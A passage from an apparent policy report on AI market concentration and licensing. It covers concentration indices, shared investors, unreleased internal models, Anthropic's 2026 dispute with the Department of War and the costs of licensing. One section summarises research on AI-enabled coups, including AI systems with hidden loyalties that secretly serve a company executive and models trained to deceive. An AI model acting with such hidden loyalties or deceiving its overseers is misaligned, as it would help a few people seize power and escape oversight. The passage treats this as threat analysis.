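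So the disagreement is about how much customers will pay for the best model. Menlo's figures are unfavorable to the fast followers. Openly published models fell from 19% to 11% of business use in a year, and Chinese ones had only 1%. Menlo also says that customers with demanding uses such as coding aren't very sensitive to price. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models, and that large companies increasingly preferred closed models.

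Despite these shares, followers can still affect the market. A cheap alternative can hold down a leader's price even if few customers use it, because the leader knows that others could switch. Menlo attributes part of the fall to a long gap in Meta's releases. Start-ups also use open models much more than large companies do. On the evidence from 2025 and early 2026, followers probably limit what developers can charge for routine work, but put much less pressure on prices for the most difficult work.

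### User data and the incentive to innovate

Goldstein and Salib answer the argument about user data by arguing that developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts difficult problems, such as math problems with easily checked answers, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Progress then depends on designing good problems and practice environments, and conversations with customers add little. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

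This is a good reply to the argument as Narechania and Sitaraman made it, before training methods changed, but it may not hold for every kind of work. Goldstein and Salib accept that a model learning an electrician's job might have to learn by directing people in real buildings, and a company with many customers could have an advantage there.

They also argue that some market power would be useful. Drawing on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they say that firms innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from an invention for a while. An AI developer would earn high profits on a new model for some months, until followers caught up, and would then need to make a better one. They therefore oppose treating developers like public utilities, with regulated prices and quality, which Vipra and Korinek thought might become necessary.

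But this is an argument that market power may be worth having, not that developers lack it. It also depends on followers catching up quickly. If they took five years, customers would pay high prices for that long, and the leader would have less reason to hurry.

### The FTC's view, and the problem of shared investors

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a conference in August 2026 that competition among developers of language models was "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to new models arriving almost every week from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to name a number, but said it was a good sign that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

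Ferguson was more worried about chips, power and construction. A company with a monopoly over something every developer needs could exploit them all, or companies could buy their way into such a position. Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales supports his concern about chips. It adds 6,889 to the index on its own, more than twice the figure for business API use in Menlo's late-2025 survey. His evidence on models is mainly about how quickly developers innovate, but developers could release models often and still charge high prices for the best model in a given month.

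Counting rival developers also assumes they are independent, but some share investors and suppliers. Google competes with Anthropic but has committed up to $40 billion to it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud services and at least $110 billion on Amazon's over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah.

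This matters because a stake in a rival can weaken the incentive to compete. If Google cuts its price and takes a customer from Anthropic, part of Anthropic's lost profit would have been Google's. Economists sometimes adjust the index for this. When one firm holds a purely financial stake in another, they add the size of the stake multiplied by the two firms' shares. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic (a figure chosen only for illustration), Menlo's late-2025 shares would give:

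0.10 × 40 × 21 = 84 points

Google doesn't control Anthropic, whose seven co-founders expect to direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on important corporate matters. Goldstein and Salib also point out that no big technology investor owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Counting Google and Anthropic as one firm, with 61% of the market, would therefore overstate concentration, raising the index from 2,770 to 4,450.

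Influence short of control is also a concern. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 merger guidelines recognise that an investor with a minority stake may influence a company. A cloud supplier may also influence a developer that depends on it for computing power.

Companies can also gain a rival's people and technology without a merger. In some recent deals, such as Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq, an established company hired a start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* explains that many such deals fall outside the rules requiring companies to notify US authorities before merging. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies had structured some of these deals to avoid notification.

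### Unreleased models and developers' own use

All of these measures are based on what developers sell or what customers use, so they don't count models that a developer has trained but not released.

Suppose two developers each have half the market, so the index is 5,000. One then trains a much better model and uses it only for its own research. Its customers still buy the old model, so the index stays at 5,000 even though that developer is now well ahead. If the new model helps it build the next one faster, its lead may grow for months before it affects sales.

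Developers use their own models in this way. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic's prospectus on the company's "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development". The prospectus warns that this could make its models more capable faster than the company can develop safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

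To spot a lead of this kind, an outsider would have to know how capable the unreleased models are, who is allowed to use them, and how much computing power the developer keeps for its own work. Sales figures don't include this information, and developers have little commercial reason to publish it.

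## Judging whether control of AI gives a few people power over everyone else

Whether the people who control a developer's best models could use them to rule others depends largely on how many people they would need to help them. The developer's share of sales doesn't show whether they could rule others.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs soldiers to put down protests, officials to collect taxes, and a population that goes to work. All of these people can refuse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that even a dictator's supporters can abandon or overthrow him if they become dissatisfied. Stead and Hobbs observe that company heads also depend on others, because boards and senior executives can challenge them.

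In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who doubts that his troops would follow him may never order a coup.

Soldiers, officials and workers can check a ruler by refusing to cooperate, but AI could remove this check if it did their work. A ruler with AI-controlled drones in place of soldiers, and AI systems in place of officials, would have far fewer people to persuade, pay or frighten. Strikes would also be much less effective. Davidson and his co-authors add that a new ruler could later replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

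Armies and civil services would probably resist such a change. Davidson and his co-authors accept that militaries will be cautious, and they expect pressure for AI systems to put the law above a leader's instructions. But they think that a war or the threat of one could lead to rushed deployment. They note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from stepping in. A partly automated army could therefore be dangerous. This doesn't show that institutions would give way. A legislature or court has its best chance of stopping a programme early on, while people still do most of the work.

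### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. If the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out, whereas human soldiers might hesitate.

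An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions. In 2025, however, Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. That could change if AI took over building new models, because fewer employees would be around to notice. Outside auditors might also have weaker AI than the company they were checking. But detection methods will improve too, so it isn't clear whether hidden loyalties would become easier or harder to detect.

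The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people or bodies can use an AI capability while others have nothing comparable. It matters most for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. If many groups had these capabilities, they could keep one another in check. Exclusive access can be dangerous even if governments and armies have barely adopted AI. It also makes hidden loyalties easier to create, because an executive who alone controlled the best research AI could have it do work that nobody else could inspect.

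All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, better than the top human experts in these fields and, for some scenarios, able to run robots that fully replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge this, as well as broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive. They thought it plausible within five or ten years. Anyone who doubts that has reason to give less weight to the risk of a coup carried out by machines. The doubt matters less when judging the risk from governments that already have police and soldiers, because facial recognition has strengthened local authorities' control in China without any of these advances.

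### Concentration inside a developer

The number of developers at the frontier is only part of the problem. Davidson and his co-authors expect concentration to increase both among AI projects and within them, where a few people may have much better access than everyone else.

Suppose five developers of equal size serve the whole market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000. If 500 people at each company can use its best internal model, 2,500 people have access. If each company then restricts that model to three executives, only 15 do. The index is still 2,000, and customers may not notice any difference.

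Access might narrow in this way for two main reasons. First, companies are likely to restrict their most dangerous capabilities, even from their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Second, many employees have access today because they need it for their research. If AI did the research, a company could take away their access without slowing its work.

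Some of these restrictions would be sensible, because giving thousands of people a model that can design weapons is also dangerous. But a rule that protects the public from terrorists may leave a few executives with exclusive access to such a model.

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one frontier AI project. It expects the number of projects to fall as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. Rivals with similar capabilities could expose or resist a company that tried to seize power, but the risk would remain serious even with several developers.

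### How a small lead could grow

Exclusive access would matter less if rivals soon caught up, as Goldstein and Salib predict fast followers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why a small lead could still become very valuable. If growth is faster than exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, the leader's proportional lead widens even when everyone is on the same growth path.

A simple example shows how this works. Let x stand for the amount of research that an actor can do, and suppose the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9. Under ordinary exponential growth at the same rate, both numbers grow by the same percentage, so the leader always has 1.11 times as much as the follower. Now suppose instead that each grows according to:

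dx/dt = x²

An actor with twice the research capacity now adds four times as much in the same short period. Starting from x<sub>0</sub>, capacity at time t is:

x(t) = x<sub>0</sub> / (1 − x<sub>0</sub>t)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
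| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 12.1 | 1.11 |

The follower always reaches a given level 0.11 units of time after the leader, which would be just under seven months if one unit were five years. The same delay gives the leader an 11% advantage at the start and a twelvefold advantage by time 0.99. Anyone who quotes a capability lead in months (how far one actor's best AI is ahead of the best available to others) should therefore also say how fast AI is improving.

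MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different curve, e<sup>t²</sup>, and start the leader one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times the follower's size at time 1 and about 150 times its size at time 2. The figures depend heavily on the curve, but the ratio grows with both curves.

The example assumes that both actors follow the same rule, that neither learns from the other, and that nothing limits growth. The last assumption must fail eventually, since the formula gives the leader infinite capacity at time 1. Shortages of chips or electricity, or experiments that take months regardless of the researcher's ability, would slow growth before then. They might slow it enough for the leader's percentage lead to shrink. If growth followed the square root of x instead of its square, for example, that lead would fall from 11% to 7% by time 0.99.

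Copying the leader would also help the follower. If copying cut the follower's delay from 0.11 to 0.01 units, the ratio at time 0.99 would be 2 instead of 12. Rapid diffusion is therefore a good answer to the growth argument if followers catch up faster as progress speeds up, but it isn't much of a safeguard if they always take seven months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to accelerate because, by their estimate, the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This estimate supports expecting faster progress once AI does a large share of research, but it doesn't establish that growth will follow either of these curves. To gain political power, a company with twelve times its rival's research capacity would still have to turn that capacity into weapons, influence or control of institutions, and others could try to stop it.

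### How serious experts think the risk is

Researchers have no historical record from which to calculate how likely AI is to concentrate power, so they have asked experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

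The experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts rated the severity of power centralisation at an average of 3.47 out of 5 under business as usual, close to the highest average, 3.49. On average, they gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), or 11% if efforts were made to reduce the risk. In a separate question, 23.5% of the experts named power centralisation among their three greatest concerns out of all 24 risks, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

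The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup or a dictatorship. The category's full name was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition covered concentrated resources and greater inequality as well as power. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad and included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the collapse of democracy around the world. An expert who expected a few companies to take most of the economic gains could have given the same answer as one who expected a military takeover.

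Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Their high ranking of power centralisation is more informative than the 18% figure, but it supports concern about economic inequality as well as political power.

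### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, shows what can happen when an AI company refuses a government's demands. The military began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

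In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government did much more than cancel a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By its own estimate, Anthropic has lost billions of dollars in business because of its exclusion, according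 to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the First Amendment, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

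Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the results differed. The appeals court decided that the 2018 procurement law in its case did not require hostile intent, only that the department be reasonable in seeing a risk. The department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

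On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic's exclusion from the military's supply chain remains in force.

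Anthropic had no monopoly when it refused. Even Menlo's relatively high estimate put its share of business API use at 40%, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military also had dealings with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Competition probably strengthened the government's position, because the government could move its work to other suppliers. The refusal also did not immediately stop the military from using Claude. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

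Changing suppliers may not have freed the military from restrictions either. OpenAI says its own contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI also says companies should help inform decisions about military use, not make them alone.

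Each side can accuse the other of having too much power. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the public never elected Anthropic to decide how the military should fight. But according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor". The government has a good case for choosing its own suppliers, but that doesn't explain why it also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

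The dispute also bears on the argument about loyal AI workforces. An AI model that refuses a request can act as a check, as a reluctant soldier can, but the appeals court accepted that the model might refuse as a reason to exclude it. The former officials warned that developers might now leave out safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes. Still, Hegseth was asking for permission to use the model lawfully, so a model that refused only illegal orders might not have caused the same conflict.

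### A checklist for political power

Stead and Hobbs define an extreme case by three conditions: acquisition of power, disempowerment of the majority, and entrenchment. These conditions help us judge how far a situation like this has gone.

A small group could acquire power in several ways. A developer might build a lead slowly or gain one suddenly when its AI starts improving itself, or someone else might steal or seize its models. Control of hardware can also give a small group power. Stead and Hobbs say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

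The group could then disempower the majority through surveillance, a coup or control over what people can find out. Its power could become entrenched if its leaders no longer need allies, if people can't put pressure on them by refusing to work, or if society can't function without the leaders' AI.

A developer with the best model has met only some of these conditions. The questions below help judge how close a real case comes to meeting all of them. Those about the capability lead and unreleased models mainly concern acquisition. The question of how many people must agree mainly concerns disempowerment, and those about dependence and outside checks mainly concern entrenchment.

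| Question | Less worrying answer | More worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the capability lead? | Rivals catch up within months while progress is steady | The lead is growing, or progress is accelerating |
| What unreleased models does the developer use? | Outsiders know what they can do | Only a few insiders know |
| How many people must agree to a major use? | Several, and some don't depend on the person asking | One person can order it |
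| How much does the government depend on one supplier? | It can switch before serious harm occurs | It has no workable substitute |
| Who outside can see misuse and stop it? | A body with both the information and the authority | Nobody independent |

The leading American AI developers appear to be close in capability. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) cites an AFP report on a document that Amodei published at the end of November. In that document, Anthropic said that only a few months often separate the main US developers, and put its own lead over the large Chinese companies at six to twelve months. These are one company's estimates of its rivals. Anthropic also said that, until January, it was adding six weeks of safety work to the development of each new model, which would use up a noticeable part of a lead of a few months.

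**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the company uses AI to speed up its own research but doesn't disclose how far ahead its internal models are. In April 2025, Forethought noted that developers already used models internally for months before releasing them and had no duty to publish what those models could do. State laws have since required more reporting on safety, but there is still no regular public record of what internal models can do or who may use them. The estimates of capability leads may therefore miss the most important gap, which is how far ahead the unreleased models are.

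The question of who must agree to a decision probably has the least public evidence. The voting arrangements of Anthropic's co-founders concern important corporate decisions and don't show how many people must approve an unusual use of a model. OpenAI's published principles list prohibited military uses, but the list doesn't show who could make an exception. Hegseth made the formal determination against Anthropic four days after announcing it, and the former officials argue that he had skipped a legally required review. If they are right, one official could make the decision before the checks meant to restrain him had taken place.

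**Government dependence.** The military was able to replace Anthropic, but it took months. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the department was still completing the move for classified work. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department no longer used Claude for war activities or in its supply chain. A supplier able to cause serious harm within days would therefore have had considerable leverage, even though substitutes existed.

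Courts have been the strongest visible outside check, since Anthropic won one ruling against the government and is still contesting the other. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. But federal testing before release is voluntary, and the new external auditors under the White House accord are only now being appointed. Journalists at The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records behind Biddle's article on military AI contracts. Courts can act only when someone brings them a case, and if misuse inside a developer were secret, employees might be the only people able to report it. There would be fewer people to report it if AI replaced most of those employees.

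## What a licence does to competition

A licence affects market concentration if it keeps some developers from selling models or makes them sell less. It can do this by adding a fixed cost, delaying releases, leaving developers unsure of approval, or limiting how many can have a licence. Delays, refusals and caps can matter much more than the cost of compliance, which gets most of the attention.

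### The cost of compliance

Much of the work of complying with a licence, such as writing the safety plan, testing the model and dealing with the regulator, is the same however many customers a developer has. Suppose, for illustration, that this work costs $20 million a year.

| What the $20 million is compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of a firm earning $40 billion | 0.05% |
| Yearly revenue of a firm earning $200 million | 10% |
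| One training run costing $1 billion | 2% |

As a share of revenue, the licence costs the smaller firm 200 times as much. If that firm had a profit margin of 5%, the licence would push it into a loss. But a firm deciding whether to train a frontier model compares the licence with its other costs, and investors willing to spend $1 billion on a training run are unlikely to refuse to spend $1.02 billion.

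A textbook model of competition shows when the licence would matter. Identical firms choose how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. With n firms in the market, each earns M/(n + 1)² a year before fixed costs, where M measures the size of the market. If every firm has fixed costs of K, firms keep entering until one more would make a loss. The market therefore supports the largest n for which:

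M / (n + 1)² ≥ K

If the market size M is $40 billion and each firm's fixed costs K are $1 billion, five firms survive, each earning about $1.11 billion before fixed costs. All five can still cover their costs if each must also buy a $20 million licence. If the market and the fixed costs are ten times smaller, five firms again survive without a licence, each earning about $111 million against fixed costs of $100 million. The same licence raises those costs to $120 million, so only four firms can stay, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

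These numbers illustrate why a licence's cost is hard to interpret without knowing a developer's other costs. They aren't forecasts, because real developers are not identical.

### Delay

A new laboratory with no product earns nothing while it waits for approval. If it spends $50 million a month on staff and computing, a two-month review costs it $100 million, five times the yearly compliance cost in the example. An established rival can keep selling its previous model during the same wait.

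Delay can also hold back the leader. If a developer can charge a high price for a new model for six months before others match it, a two-month review could shorten that period by a third, provided the followers keep working and don't face the same wait.

A deadline limits the damage a slow review can do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would review covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so inaction would delay release by at most 60 days. If the review finished on time, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which could take longer.

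### Uncertainty about refusal

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that will bring in $1.3 billion, after the cost of serving customers, if the government approves it. Certain approval means a profit of $300 million. With a 90% chance of approval, the expected profit is:

0.9 × $1.3 billion − $1 billion = $170 million

The 10% risk of refusal costs the developer $130 million on average. If the chance of approval were below 77%, the developer would expect to lose money on the model and shouldn't train it.

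If the government decided before training rather than after it, a refused developer would save its $1 billion, and the expected profit would be 0.9 × $300 million, or $270 million. That is an argument for licensing the developer or its training plan, although officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Incumbents usually cope better with this risk. They can spread it over several models, and they know from experience what officials will accept. Written reasons for a refusal would help newcomers fix the problem and apply again. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X makes this argument and adds that a court or a rival evaluator can't test an unexplained verdict.

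### A cap on the number of licences

If the government issues only N licences, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't fall below 10,000/N, its value when N firms have equal market shares. The minimum is 3,333 with three licences and 2,000 with five, and even 2,000 counts as highly concentrated. A cap has no effect if it is higher than the number of firms that would enter without it.

Licence holders then have a strong reason to keep the cap low. New York's taxi medallions, which the city issued in limited numbers, sold for more than $1 million each at their peak in the early 2010s. Most of that price came from the limit on competing taxis, so each new medallion would have lowered the value of the others.

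A pause can work like a temporary cap. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to The Standard, nobody could train a covered system or deploy an unreleased one until a new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Systems already on sale could apparently stay on sale. If so, no new sellers could enter at the frontier until the pause ended, which could take years if the department remained understaffed.

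### Is the licence or the price of computing keeping entrants out?

Abolishing the licence would probably bring no new companies to the frontier. Anthropic spent about $12.7 billion in 2025, and $20 million is 0.16% of that. A company that can't raise billions of dollars can't compete at the frontier, with or without a licence. The licence could still keep other companies out if it brought long delays or a serious risk of refusal.

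The $20 million licence is a greater burden for fast followers. If the cost of matching a $650 million model falls to $81 million in two years, as the trend cited earlier implies, the licence goes from 3% of the training cost to 25%. The licence would also cost nearly four times as much as DeepSeek's reported training run for V3.

Whether a rule covers followers depends on how it defines a frontier model. A common rule of thumb puts the computation used in training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives:

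6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

V3 would therefore have fallen below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the superintelligence bill, but later followers may exceed it. If a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures for illustration), 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $139 million and 10<sup>25</sup> cost about $14 million. At the lower threshold, the licence in the example could cost more than the training run.

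A threshold in dollars would exempt larger and larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act has such a threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The Act would apply only if training the system cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and, where the operator offers the system to others, only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This protects competitors that train models cheaply, but it would also miss a dangerous model that had become cheap to train.

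Open-weight developers often earn little or nothing from people who run their models, so they can't easily pass on the cost of a licence. They also can't monitor every user or recall every copy once the weights are public, so a licence that required either would in effect prohibit open release.

Losing these developers could matter more than their small share of sales suggests. Menlo Ventures estimated that open models made up 11% of business use in late 2025. If all those customers moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in proportion to their current shares, the index calculated from Menlo's figures would rise from 2,770 to about 3,506. This assumes that none of the three firms' own shares came from open models. The remaining firms would also have less reason to keep prices down.

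### What happened in other regulated industries

Bank charters are the closest comparison, because nobody can open a bank without official permission. More than 2,000 new banks opened in the United States from 1990 to 2008, but only seven from 2009 to 2013. Many bankers blamed the regulations that followed the financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), by the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates how entry had depended on economic conditions such as interest rates and local demand. It concludes that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made new banks unprofitable.

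Regulation therefore explains at most a quarter of the fall in new banks, assuming the model captured economic conditions correctly, though that is still a lot of banks that never opened. The share would probably be smaller for frontier AI, because entry takes billions of dollars, while starting a bank takes tens of millions. Banking may be a better guide for a follower with modest training costs.

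George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives an older and much higher estimate for the same industry, citing research which found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. Regulators could then reject a new bank because they thought a town already had enough banks. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of that policy. But the difference fits the reasoning above, since a regulator that can refuse entrants on those grounds is imposing an unannounced cap on the number of firms.

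Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and that it mostly serves their interests. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States with more trucks on farms set higher limits, as did states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. States with better roads also set higher limits, perhaps simply because those roads could bear more weight. The pattern suggests that interest groups influenced the rules, but it doesn't show that every rule an industry supports will protect it.

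AI companies have asked for regulation. Amuse on X cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, and says Vice President Vance was uneasy that frontier companies were asking for rules. According to WLRN, President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. These remarks are a good reason to check who would bear the costs. A company might also support a law because it expects worse laws from the states, or because customers will trust a supervised product more.

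*The Regulation of Entry* (Simeon Djankov and colleagues, 2002) examined whether entry rules protect the public from bad firms, as their supporters say, by measuring the official steps, time and fees needed to start a standard small company in 85 countries. The average country required about ten procedures, 47 working days and fees worth 47% of a year's income per person. Countries with heavier requirements had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but no better public or private goods. The comparison can't prove that the rules caused the corruption, since badly run countries may have more of both. It also provides little direct evidence about AI, because registering an ordinary small company involves no risk of mass casualties. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a licence improves safety just because it is hard to get.

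The European Union's data protection regulation provides more recent evidence from the technology industry, although it requires no licence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers, for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week later, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

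In this case customers caused the concentration. A website worried about fines had reason to drop a supplier it knew little about and keep Google. Hospitals and banks might treat an unfamiliar AI developer the same way, even if it had a valid licence. Their caution could fade once the rules became familiar, as it did for most of the websites' suppliers. But web tools cost far less to develop than frontier models, so the 17% figure isn't a forecast for AI.

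### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would establish federal oversight of frontier developers, with duties that increase with company size. The bill counts both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
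| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside assessor that reports at least every six months |

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the 10<sup>26</sup> operations include those used for later substantial modifications as well as the original training run. A developer could therefore reach the threshold by improving an existing model.

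These tiers keep the fixed cost small relative to what a developer already spends. A developer that just qualifies as very large spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the $20 million in the example would be 0.6% of that. One that just qualifies as large spends $333 million a year, and even if its lighter duties cost the full $20 million, they would add 6%. A start-up with revenue of no more than $50 million over three years stays out of the large tier however much it spends.

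The tiers also spare more mid-sized companies than the June draft did. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June draft would have required frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to undergo licensed audits every six months. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the June draft would cover. A newcomer earning $600 million a year would have needed the same audits, but under the July bill its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion would leave it well short of the top tier.

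The sponsors' claim that the bill targets a few companies is therefore broadly right. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Companies behind the frontier would enter the lowest tier as 10<sup>26</sup> operations became cheaper, but they would mainly have to publish reports. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This stops officials from expanding the rule to small developers, but it also means they would need a new law to cover a dangerous developer with a small budget.

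### Delay and refusal under the bill

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register, in the sense defined earlier, rather than obtain an ordinary licence. A large developer must file a statement and pay a fee to work on frontier models. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because they think the developer is unsafe.

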